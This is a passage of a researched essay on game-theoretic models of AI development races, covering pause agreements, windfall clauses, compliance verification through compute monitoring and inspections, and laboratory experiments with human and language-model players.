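| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, removing the contest afterward closes only 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65 percent. These figures assume a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25 percent, the three figures fall to 69, 20 and 44 percent, so the contest is no longer the larger cause on average.

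The contest's importance is partly built into the model, as Gan acknowledges. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, then makes the contest strong enough to produce that result. The model therefore shows how large the incentive to race would have to be if labs behaved this way, but does not measure the actual incentive.

A promise by every lab to follow the common rule would need outside enforcement, because at the rule's pace the value of a month is only 0.25 percent, far below the 8.3 percent at which a lab would choose to go slowly. If one lab kept to the rule anyway, the other two would cut their capability spending only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as a rule for all three would bring.

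Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. If the audits led every lab to raise its safety spending from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, racing labs would raise their capability spending from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, the probability would be 4 percent.

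Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. It could still make the race much safer, and a fall of 21 percentage points would be a large benefit. But the 25 percent is Gan's assumption, and the accord, as the paper describes it, does not require labs to spend that much.

A smaller prize for leadership can also slow the race. If the prize makes up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, and the contest is otherwise the same, racing labs cut capability spending from 50 to 8 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent, without any lab promising to slow down or anyone having to inspect the labs.

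### Sharing the winner's gains

Under a windfall clause, each firm promises to donate part of its extremely large profits to good causes if it wins, which makes the prize smaller. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to the 2016 race model by Armstrong and colleagues. A firm that loses still benefits from the winner's donation, so losing is less bad for it and it has less reason to cut its safety tests.

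The effect depends on the share that the winner gives away, τ, and on how much the firms value the causes. The report measures the second with donation enmity, which is 0 if a firm values the donation as much as its own profits and 1 if it thinks the donation is as bad as a disaster. Writing w for donation enmity, the firms behave as if their enmity had fallen from e to

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

In a race between two firms with an enmity of 0.5 and a capability spread of 2, who learn each other's capabilities when the race begins, the risk of disaster is 23 percent without a clause. If they pledge half the prize and their donation enmity is 0.2, the risk falls to 13 percent, and each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.58 to 0.67 because the extra safety is worth more than the donations cost. In this race, the firms gain even from pledging the whole prize if donation enmity is below about 0.4.

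The same clause can turn the prisoner's dilemma above into an assurance game. With an enmity of 0.6 and a donation enmity of 0.2, this happens when the pledge exceeds about 53 percent. Neither developer then has to check whether the other is testing. With a pledge of 80 percent, a developer will test if it is at least 41 percent confident that its rival will too.

The clause does need enforcement after the race, when the winner might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts, as the report acknowledges. If the two developers thought the winner had only a 50 percent chance of paying, even a pledge of the whole prize would leave them in the prisoner's dilemma. Compliance in this case is hard to compel but easy to check, since everybody can see whether the winner has paid.

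A firm may also regret signing once it learns that it is ahead. The report argues, however, that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning everyone's capabilities. A leader whose small lead allows it a safety level of only 0.4 would about double its payoff with a suitable clause. But a leader far enough ahead to test fully without the clause only loses money under it. In the race with an enmity of 0.5 and a capability spread of 2, the leader is that far ahead 56 percent of the time, which seems to weaken the report's conclusion. Its withdrawal would do little harm to safety, because it would still test fully.

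The report does not solve the case in which each firm knows only its own capability when it decides whether to sign. According to the report, pledges would then signal hidden capability. A firm that refused to sign might reveal that it expected to win, and its rivals could respond by cutting their safety testing.

### When danger makes restraint self-enforcing

Many critics think a pause on superintelligence is infeasible because each state would gain by continuing development. Roussel and colleagues argue that whether states would gain depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

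In the model, each of two states either pauses, which is perfectly safe, or races, which carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. When W is 1, a C of 3 corresponds to an enmity of 0.25.

A state's choice also depends on x, the probability that the other state would win if both did the same thing. Racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by a factor b. Writing s for the safety level of a racing state, here 0.85, a state prefers to pause if:

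- C ≥ W(1 − 1/b)x/(1 − s) − 1, when its rival pauses.
- C ≥ sW(b − 1)x/(1 − s) − 1, when its rival races.

In the main case, W is 1 and b is about 4.5. The formulas then give these minimum values of C:

| | To pause if the rival pauses | To pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Two states that are level | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader, with a lead of 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Laggard, 0.2 behind | 3.6 | 16.4 |

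If the states are level, both race when C is below 1.6 and both pause when it is above 8.9. Between those values they are in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause only if the other does. If one state leads by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that racing adds to a state's score, the leader pauses whatever its rival does once C is above 1.4. The laggard races until C reaches 3.6, and above that both pause. A clear lead can therefore make a mutual pause the only equilibrium at a lower C than equality does, but it also lets the laggard take advantage of the leader's caution when C is between 1.4 and 3.6.

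The model's parameter σ measures how much luck affects which state wins, and is the inverse of decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas one of the states always wins. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for evenly matched states to 0.8 and 2.2.

The model assumes that both states know the gap between them. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that hiding it would make a pause easier to sustain, and a simple case supports this. Suppose one state leads by 0.2 but neither knows which. A mutual pause becomes an equilibrium when C is above 0.7, and the only equilibrium when C is above 2.0, compared with 3.6 when the gap is known. Neither state has private information in this case, and a state that privately knew it was behind would have more reason to race.

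The main disagreement is over how high C is in reality. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes as signs that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. This evidence shows rising concern, but a government can worry about catastrophe and still be more afraid of losing. They also quote an opposing commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, which warns that a moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. That objection applies to pausing alone and has little bearing on a pause that both countries keep.

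An incentive to cheat does not necessarily rule out an agreement, so the infeasibility view overstates this problem too. In Gan's example, both countries would gain by cheating undetected, but a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter them. The infeasibility view is more convincing when rivals are nearly level, because they have little time to respond, and when they can hide their capabilities, because neither can then tell how much monitoring it needs.

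Shared danger reduces the trust needed for an agreement. In the moratorium model, when neither state is ahead, the confidence each needs that its rival will pause falls from 79 percent when C is 2 to 48 percent when C is 3 and 20 percent when C is 5. But each state must also believe that its rival sees the danger, and a state's view of the danger is private information.

Greater danger can also weaken enforcement. Gan assumes that a country responds to cheating by restarting its own program, which makes sense only if racing is better than waiting. When Gan replaces the game's mild risks with those of the underlying scenario, where a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather wait even after catching its rival cheating. Its threat to restart isn't credible until 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly. At the baseline monitoring cost, the agreement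 can hold only from then until month 10.4.

An agreement is therefore especially fragile if one country fears catastrophe and the other secretly doubts the danger. The doubting country has a reason to cheat, and the fearful one may be unwilling to restart the race in response. A penalty that doesn't involve racing, such as cutting off trade or the supply of chips, would avoid this problem if the fearful country could impose it.

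## What compliance verification reveals, and why rivals hide it

Every agreement described so far would work better if cheating were easier to detect, and the simplest way to make it easier is for each side to let the other inspect it. Both would save the cost of spying, and neither would have to race against a rival that had already stopped. Yet states and firms work hard to keep secrets, and some have refused inspections that could have cleared them.

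### Bluffing and hiding strength

War poses a similar puzzle. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) points out that because fighting is costly, there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer. They could find it if they shared what they knew about their armies and their resolve, but each side also wants the best settlement it can get. A weak state can gain by exaggerating its strength, and a strong one may hide its strength so that its enemy does not prepare.

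Statements alone don't help. Suppose a state would demand less from a rival that promised to fight. The rival would then promise to fight whether or not it meant to, and the state would learn nothing. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. (Cheap talk works in Baliga and Sjöström's model only because some governments care more about matching their rival than about soothing it.)

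Fearon's example of hidden strength is Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Russia might have made concessions if it had known this. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims, and Japan would have reduced its chances of winning by explaining how it planned to fight.

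In Fearon's account, states already have private information when bargaining starts. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, show that states will create it. Their states begin with no private information and choose how much to arm before they bargain. If a rival were sure that a state had armed, it would offer good terms whether or not the state had done so, and the state could save its money by not arming. If the rival were sure that the state had not armed, it would offer bad terms, and the state would gain by arming in secret. As in the inspection games, each side therefore keeps the other guessing, even though this risks war.

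### How secrecy can unravel

An army can sometimes prove its strength easily. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, a Confederate army surrounded a Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. The Union commander, John Wilder, had already refused several demands to surrender because he thought the Confederates might be bluffing. He asked to see their army, and a Confederate general rode along the lines with him while he counted the guns. Wilder surrendered without another battle. Lindsey (2015) tells this story in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* and adds that Meirowitz and Sartori's model also ends in peace if states can perfectly reveal their capabilities.

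The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that secrecy should collapse by itself where such proof exists. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls this "full unraveling". Suppose that strength is spread evenly between 0 and 1, any player can prove its strength for free, and each player gains by looking stronger.

- If nobody discloses, a rival assumes that everyone has the average strength of 0.5. Every player above 0.5 then gains by proving its strength.
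- Silence now means a strength below 0.5, or 0.25 on average, so players between 0.25 and 0.5 also disclose.
- The average for the silent players falls to 0.125, then 0.0625 and so on, until only the very weakest has nothing to gain by speaking.

The rival ends up knowing every player's strength, even when a player would have preferred to hide it, so a law forcing disclosure would be unnecessary.

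The argument fails if some players cannot prove their claims. Suppose one player in four has no proof and the rival can't tell which. A player may then be silent only because it lacks proof. The rival estimates that silent players have an average strength of 0.33, and every player weaker than that stays silent even if it has proof. If only one player in 25 lacks proof, those below 0.17 still stay silent.

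A player may also choose which of its evidence to show. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026), a sender publicly commits to one experiment, but can privately run more and publish only the results it likes. If the audience is unsure enough about how many more the sender can run, and the sender would be tempted to publish selectively, the sender does worse than if it could commit to running no others. A developer that publishes one reassuring safety test could have the same problem, even if it has no bad results to report.

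The unraveling also stops if proving strength reduces a player's payoff. If the reduction is 0.1, in the same units as strength, players below 0.2 stay silent. A player at exactly 0.2 would be left with 0.1 after proving it, which equals the strength a rival assumes a silent player has.

A rival can also exploit what it learns, which is a more serious problem for arms races. Lindsey models a state that may or may not have a better plan of attack than the obvious one. To illustrate, suppose the obvious attack succeeds 50 percent of the time if the enemy leaves that approach unguarded and 30 percent if the enemy guards it. A strong state also has a secret plan that succeeds 83 percent of the time if unguarded and 50 percent if guarded. If they fight, each side loses the equivalent of 5 percent of the disputed prize. If the state reveals whether it has the secret plan, the enemy knows which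 approach to guard, and the two sides settle for shares that match their chances of winning. Suppose also that if the state stays silent and fights, the enemy guards each approach half the time.

| Expected payoff | Reveal and settle | Conceal and fight |
|---|---|---|
| State with only the obvious plan | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| State with a strong secret plan | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Both types prefer to hide, although proof is free and the war destroys a tenth of the prize. The weak type gains because the enemy spreads its defenses to meet a threat that doesn't exist. In 1943 the Allies encouraged Germany to expect an attack on Greece that they could not have carried out, and so faced a weaker defense in Sicily.

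Firms face a similar problem. A contractor that proves its costs gives its customer a reason to pay no more than those costs. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations of this kind and finds that, in at least some equilibria, the informed side is worse off when it can prove what it knows than when it can't. An AI developer also risks being copied if it shows how it achieved a result.

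Finally, the unraveling argument assumes that every player wants to look stronger, but not every player in a race does. In the 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that looks stronger can discourage its rival. A laggard would rather look weak, because a leader that thinks it is far ahead will test more and may be easier to overtake. A rival could therefore read silence as either strength or weakness.

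Secrecy is still not inevitable, because a state cannot influence a rival with a weapon the rival doesn't know about. *Conceal or Reveal?* argues that in a long peacetime competition, a state can benefit from revealing a hidden capability, depending partly on how unique it is.

### Too opaque to trust or too revealing to accept

An arms agreement requires each side to prove only that it is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often can't prove this without revealing much more.

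They model two states that bargain repeatedly over a dispute. One can secretly invest in weapons, and the other can respond by attacking or by arming itself. A deal would save both sides these costs, but it has to meet two requirements:

- The transparency requirement is that monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it.
- The security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

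The requirements can conflict, as an invented example shows. The disputed issues are worth 10 in total, and each side values the next period at 90 percent of the present one. Conflict now would leave the monitoring state with 6.5 and the other state with 2. Secret arming lowers the other state's payoff by 0.1 per period and succeeds 20 percent of the time, and success raises its payoff from conflict from 2 to 6. By Coe and Vaynman's formulas, a deal needs monitoring that catches at least 32 percent of arming attempts in each period.

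If spies and satellites can achieve that, the states can make a "closed" deal without inspections. If they catch only 20 percent, inspections can catch more, but each extra ten percentage points of detection also shifts 0.2 of the value of a conflict from the inspected state to its rival. The minimum then rises to 39 percent, because a state that inspections have exposed gains more by arming. There is also now a maximum of 61 percent, above which the deal cannot give the rival enough to keep it from attacking and still give the inspected state enough to keep it from shutting out the inspectors and arming. Any level between 39 and 61 percent would work. If each ten points of detection shifted 0.5 instead, the safe maximum would be 36 percent. A state would still gain from arming secretly at that level, so no deal would be possible.

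Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would get the same response as it would without a deal, and both states would lose the savings from the deal. They conclude that a deal requires neither trust nor peaceful motives.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) disagrees, because it doubts that hostile states will ever limit weapons they consider critical to their goals and says that Washington is reluctant to act when opponents break agreements. In the model, a hostile state will comply if cheating brings a swift enough response, which offers an answer to the first objection. The second is harder to dismiss, since the model assumes that the response will come.

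The main evidence comes from Iraq, which by 1996 had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction, though it planned to resume them when sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programs and keeping him safe. Nearly all the obstructed visits involved such sites, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss whether an inspection request would threaten the regime.

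The recordings and the choice of sites are strong evidence about Saddam's motives. Coe and Vaynman also claim that without this trade-off the two countries would have avoided the 2003 war. This claim is less certain, because the United States was already trying to overthrow Saddam and might have continued even if inspectors had cleared Iraq.

A neutral inspector could in theory avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state complied. But each side would have to believe that the inspector was impartial and that the other side had not infiltrated it, which Iraq had good reason to doubt.

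### Disclosure with conditions attached

Coe and Vaynman argue that the problem arises because the monitoring state cannot commit not to exploit what it learns. DiGiovanni and Clifton ask what would happen if it could make that commitment.

In their example, two countries dispute a territory. Country 2's army is either strong or weak, and Country 2 also has a vulnerable site that Country 1 could raid if it knew the location. Inspectors who came to assess the army would find the site too. To add some numbers, suppose that a strong Country 2 would win a war 70 percent of the time and a weak one 30 percent, and that each side's losses from war are worth 0.1 of the territory. Country 1 thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that Country 2 is strong, so it offers 0.2 of the territory, just enough to satisfy a weak opponent.

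A strong Country 2 rejects the offer and fights, which is worth 0.6 to it. If it let the inspectors in, Country 1 would raise its offer to 0.6 but then carry out a raid. If the raid reduced Country 2's payoff by 0.2, Country 2 would be left with 0.4. It therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the countries go to war although both would have preferred a settlement.

Now suppose Country 2 can make its disclosure conditional, admitting inspectors only if Country 1 has bound itself not to raid and to hand over 0.7 of the territory if Country 2's army proves strong. A strong Country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and Country 1 gets 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it would expect from fighting a strong army.

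DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general version of this result. They assume that players can commit in advance to disclosures and actions that depend on the others' commitments. Any achievable outcome can then be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what it could secure while the others punished it and withheld their information from it. This includes the efficient outcomes, in which no player could be made better off without making another worse off. Players must be able to withhold information from a cheat, since disclosing it unconditionally would let the cheat exploit them while they punished it.

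The theorem describes an ideal case in which computer programs can read each other's code. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that current systems lack the necessary abilities, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that requiring players to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical. Governments would have an even harder time, because they'd need some way to bind a rival before showing it anything. On a smaller scale, though, a state could follow the same order by requiring tested safeguards on inspectors' equipment and reports before it opened a site.

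### Showing conduct without showing capability

These models suggest that rivals should reveal their conduct, such as whether they have stopped work or run the agreed tests, but keep their capability private where they can.

The case for revealing conduct is strong. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* describes a model he developed with Alexandre Debs in which a state decides whether to invest in arms that would shift the balance of power. If its adversaries can see the decision perfectly, peace always prevails, because the state expects that investing would provoke a preventive war, so it does not invest. Revealing capability is less reliably beneficial, since in the one-shot race models it lowers the risk in some races and raises it in others.

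The INF Treaty of 1987 shows that states can verify compliance without exposing other military secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, which satellites could not track because they were carried on mobile launchers. Such inspections would also have exposed permitted missiles and American stealth technology, and the United States eventually decided that it could not accept its own proposal. American negotiators later proposed access to a single production facility, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. This proposal and a change of view in the Soviet leadership led to the treaty.

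When an agreement limits capability itself, inspectors cannot check compliance without learning about capability. Between the world wars, Britain opposed the inspections that limits on land and air forces would have required. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and inspections would have shown France that a British guarantee against German attack was worth little. Large warships did not pose this problem, because spies and newspapers could count them in the shipyards. An AI agreement that capped what a system could do would resemble the limits on land and air forces, because inspectors would have to measure the system's capabilities to check compliance.

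Evidence of conduct can also reveal capability. In the earlier example with hidden readiness, two ready developers both tested as long as each thought the other was unlikely to be ready. Suppose an inspector certifies that a developer has begun its tests. Only a developer with a working system can begin testing, so the rival learns from the certificate that the developer is ready. If each received such a certificate about the other, both would release without finishing their tests. An inspector that reported only violations would avoid this, because a developer that was testing and one with nothing to test would get the same clean report.

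Secrecy about capability also has a drawback, because rivals may need a rough idea of each other's capability to decide how much monitoring to require. In Gan's model of a pause, two followers that looked the same from the outside could sustain agreements of very different lengths, because one could catch up much faster than the other.

### What checks on AI agreements could show in 2026

Proposals for verifying compliance with AI agreements mostly focus on computing power, because advanced AI chips come from a handful of suppliers and large data centers are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research. The table summarizes some of the main methods.

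| Method | What it could show | What it would leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and power and network measurements at declared data centers | Whether chips are running, and signs of prohibited work | Activity at undeclared sites |
| Rerunning declared training work | Whether the declaration was accurate | Work that nobody declared |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Where new chips go | The location of chips sold earlier |
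| Satellite images | Large data centers | Many smaller sites, and what any site is computing |
| Automated review of research code | Whether the code breaks the rules | Research outside the review |

Inside declared sites, checks can come close to revealing only conduct. The simplest is to confirm that the chips are switched off, which reveals little about how good the owner's AI is. If the chips keep running, some proposed methods would use cryptography to prove what kind of training took place without exposing the details. Scher suggests a similar approach for research code, in which an AI would read everything but report only possible violations to human inspectors. This would do much the same job as the missile sensor and need similar trust, since both sides would have to be confident that the AI was competent, that nobody could manipulate it, and that it had seen the right code. Scher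 says that some of the 28 methods are not ready to use.

Undeclared computing is harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI, using public sources and focusing on large sites, located facilities that hold about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It could trace 15.7 million chips, or 78 percent, to the company that owns them. Hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Governments with inspection rights and intelligence services could find many more chips, so these figures are a minimum. Satellites can reliably detect data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 high-end chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous systems need less computing power, finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail. They consider only technical feasibility,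 so political resistance could cause problems much sooner.

Research leaves fewer traces than large-scale training. Scher cites an estimate that developers produced about half of the algorithmic innovations in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone trying to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to notice. A pause verified only by monitoring chips would therefore probably slow secret progress without stopping it.

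People can reveal activity that technical monitoring misses. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects, and recommends secure channels, rewards and asylum for their families. The precedent is an American program for reporting financial misconduct, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also proposes full-time auditors inside AI companies, like the inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

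Most of these methods would check whether a developer had stopped or slowed down, and fewer would show whether it had run its safety tests properly. A resident auditor could probably do that, but tests for dangerous abilities also measure capability, so a developer would want to know who else would see the results before agreeing to an auditor.

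## Experiments, war games and language-model players

The models assume that players work out their best reply and expect their rivals to do the same. In laboratory experiments, people given just the rules and some money to play for only partly match the models' predictions.

### Investors with private costs

*Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010) reports the laboratory test closest to a preemption race with private information. A 2008 working paper by the same authors, with the same title, gives the design in detail. Each player watches the value of an investment fluctuate around an upward trend. The first player to take it gets its current value minus a private cost, and the others get nothing. The opportunity can also vanish at any moment, so waiting is risky even without rivals. Waiting for the value to rise corresponds to safety testing, because it improves what the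 winner gets but may let somebody else win.

Each player's cost is a random number between 50 and 80. In theory, a player without rivals should wait until the value is 1.5 or 1.8 times the cost, depending on how the value moves and how likely the opportunity is to vanish. With two rivals, the threshold in the Bayesian Nash equilibrium is slightly below (2C + 80)/3, where C is the player's own cost. A player with a cost of 56 should wait for a value of 84 or 101 without rivals, but only for a value just under 64 with two rivals.

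Seventy-two people played 10 rounds alone and then 25 rounds in groups of three, with new groups each round. They learned whether a rival had moved first only after the round ended. The median investment value was about 80 or 87 when they played alone and 66 or 67 when they competed. The player with the lowest cost won about 80 percent of the time, and the one with the highest cost won less than 5 percent of the time. As predicted, changing how the value moved made a large difference when people played alone but hardly any when they had rivals.

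Other predictions were less accurate. Players without rivals also invested too early, so competition doesn't explain all the haste. In equilibrium, the markup (the value at which a player invests, minus the cost) falls by about one point for every three points of extra cost, but most players seem to have used roughly the same markup whatever their cost. Markups began at 7 or 8 points, close to the best constant markup, and then fell by 0.1 to 0.2 points per round. Players therefore came to invest earlier than was best for them, although their earnings stayed close to the equilibrium level.

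This is good evidence that preemption occurs when rivals have private information, but the experiment never made the costs public, so it can't show whether people would have waited longer if they had known their rivals' costs. Everyone also saw the same value, so the hidden costs resemble private motives more than private progress. Investing early harmed nobody, so the experiment also leaves out the harm that an early release might cause.

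*Clock games* (Brunnermeier and Morgan, 2010) comes closer to hidden progress. Each player receives a signal at a random time and decides how long to wait before moving. In theory, players wait less when their signals arrive closer together, and if moves are visible, everyone follows as soon as one player moves. The experimental results were broadly consistent with both predictions. The first prediction resembles Bobtcheff and colleagues' finding that rivals known to have started together do not wait at all.

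In other contests, each side would prefer the other to give up first. Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, ran 3,800 such contests, with players acting as firms deciding when to leave an overcrowded market. Their exit times were surprisingly close to the model's exact predictions. This gives some support to models like Fudenberg and Koh's, in which each firm may prefer that its rival stop first, though the experiment did not involve dangerous technology.

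### Evolutionary models of an AI race

Laboratory work on AI races grew out of evolutionary game theory, which Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) use in *To regulate or not*. Players tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own, with occasional random changes, rather than calculate a best reply. The model tracks which strategies spread.

In each round of the race, two developers choose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development costs c and moves a developer forward one step. Unsafe development costs nothing and moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. The developers share a benefit b each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to complete W steps wins a large prize, B. A developer that always chooses unsafe development loses everything with probability p. It also has some chance each round of being found out, in which case it earns nothing that round.

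If the prize is much larger than the round benefits, only the prize matters. Measured in units of B/W, the average payoffs per round are:

- 1/2 for each of two safe developers.
- (1 − p)s/2 for each of two unsafe developers, who finish s times faster.
- (1 − p)s for an unsafe developer facing a safe one, which gets 0.

Two developers are better off both being safe than both being unsafe if 1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, or p > 1 − 1/s. But safety spreads through the population only if safe developers earn more than unsafe ones against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires 1/2 > (1 − p)(s + s/2), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

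With s at 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between these thresholds, developers would be better off if they all developed safely, but imitation leads them to develop unsafely. Above 78 percent, they come to develop safely without regulation. Below 33 percent, everyone in the model gets a higher payoff from unsafe development, and Han and colleagues argue that regulation there would do harm. They find the same when a setback hurts both racers. But they measure welfare only by the developers' payoffs, so their argument against regulation does not apply if a disaster would also harm the public.

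The chance of being found out does not appear in either threshold, because losing one round's earnings is very small compared with the prize. It matters a great deal in a very long race, as the round payoffs in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) show. With b at 4, c at 1, s at 1.5 and a 50 percent chance of being found out, a safe developer averages 1.40 per round against an even mix of rivals, while an unsafe one averages 1.35 before any setback, so safety spreads even if setbacks never happen.

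Cimpeanu and colleagues also vary which developers compete with each other in their simulations. Unsafe play falls markedly when a few developers have many rivals and most have only a few. Placing the developers on a regular grid makes almost no difference. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through its best-connected members, though they have not tested this on real firms.

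These models do not include private information about capability. A developer may copy its rival's last move, but it never has to guess how far along the rival is.

### Safe and unsafe choices in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han ran this kind of race as an experiment in which people recruited online played in pairs, each as a company. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. In each round, each player earned 1 unit if both chose the safe option and 2 if both chose the unsafe one. If only one player chose the unsafe option, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6.

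The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who was further ahead won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

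These rules make a single unsafe choice very tempting. Two players who always choose safe for nine rounds get 59 units each. If one of them chooses unsafe once and the other does not respond, that player wins the race outright. Even with a 90 percent ceiling, its chance of a setback is only 10 percent, so it gets about 99 units on average.

The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis uses 338. The table shows how often participants chose the unsafe option from the second round onward. The last column gives the evolutionary model's prediction at its reference setting, as reported in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

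| Risk ceiling | Participants | Unsafe choices | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 99% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 2% |

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely at a ceiling of 90 percent than at 60, and people's general tolerance for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict their unsafe choices. The data supported neither, and did not show the sharp drop between 60 and 90 percent that the evolutionary model predicted. The model can match the averages better if imitation is weak and random changes are common, but the researchers chose those settings after seeing the results.

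The experimenters added the 10 percent ceiling later, after seeing that people did not behave as the original model predicted. Players were unsafe somewhat more often at this level, but the difference is only just statistically significant. (One figure caption in the preprint gives the opposite direction, but the averages are clear.) The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. In regressions that account for nationality and other characteristics, the ceiling has no significant effect.

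### Following a rival's last move

Since the planned comparisons had found nothing, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 individual decisions. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an unsafe choice. Their fullest version gives these results:

| Factor | Coefficient | Odds of an unsafe choice | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent chose unsafe last round | 0.607 | × 1.83 | 0.002 |
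| The player is one step further ahead | −0.296 | × 0.74 | 0.048 |
| The player chose unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | × 1.24 | Between 0.05 and 0.1 |

The first row applies to a player who was safe in the last round and is at an average position in the race. If such a player had a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe after the opponent's safe move, the chance would be about 65 percent after an unsafe move. The second row applies when both players were safe in the last round. Falling one step further behind would then raise a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe to about 57 percent.

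These results are exploratory: the researchers found them by searching the data, not by testing a prediction they had already made. Anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance, and a p-value does not account for all the patterns that somebody might have looked for, so the results are best treated as hypotheses for a new experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han add that the results are associations and do not isolate the effect of one round's choice on the next.

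The tendency to follow an opponent is the more convincing of the two main findings. It is significant in all four regressions in the main analysis that include it. But the preregistered regression, which lets each pair have its own general level of unsafe play, gives a coefficient of only 0.282 (p = 0.057), so some of the apparent imitation may reflect differences between pairs.

The evidence that falling behind makes people play unsafely is much weaker, although the paper takes its title from this claim. Without the first-round choice in the regression, the coefficient for race position is −0.238 and no longer significant. The effect of position also changes sign if the player was unsafe in the last round and the opponent was safe. The relevant coefficients then add up to 0.17, so being one step further ahead goes with more unsafe play. One likely reason is that unsafe choices put a player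 ahead, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to choose unsafe anyway.

Players started from the same position and had the same abilities. At every step, they could see each other's last choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. The experiment therefore cannot show how people behave when they don't know how close a rival is.

### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse*, from August 2026, put language models through the same two-player race and compared their first five rounds with those of the human players. The share of unsafe choices varied widely:

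| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

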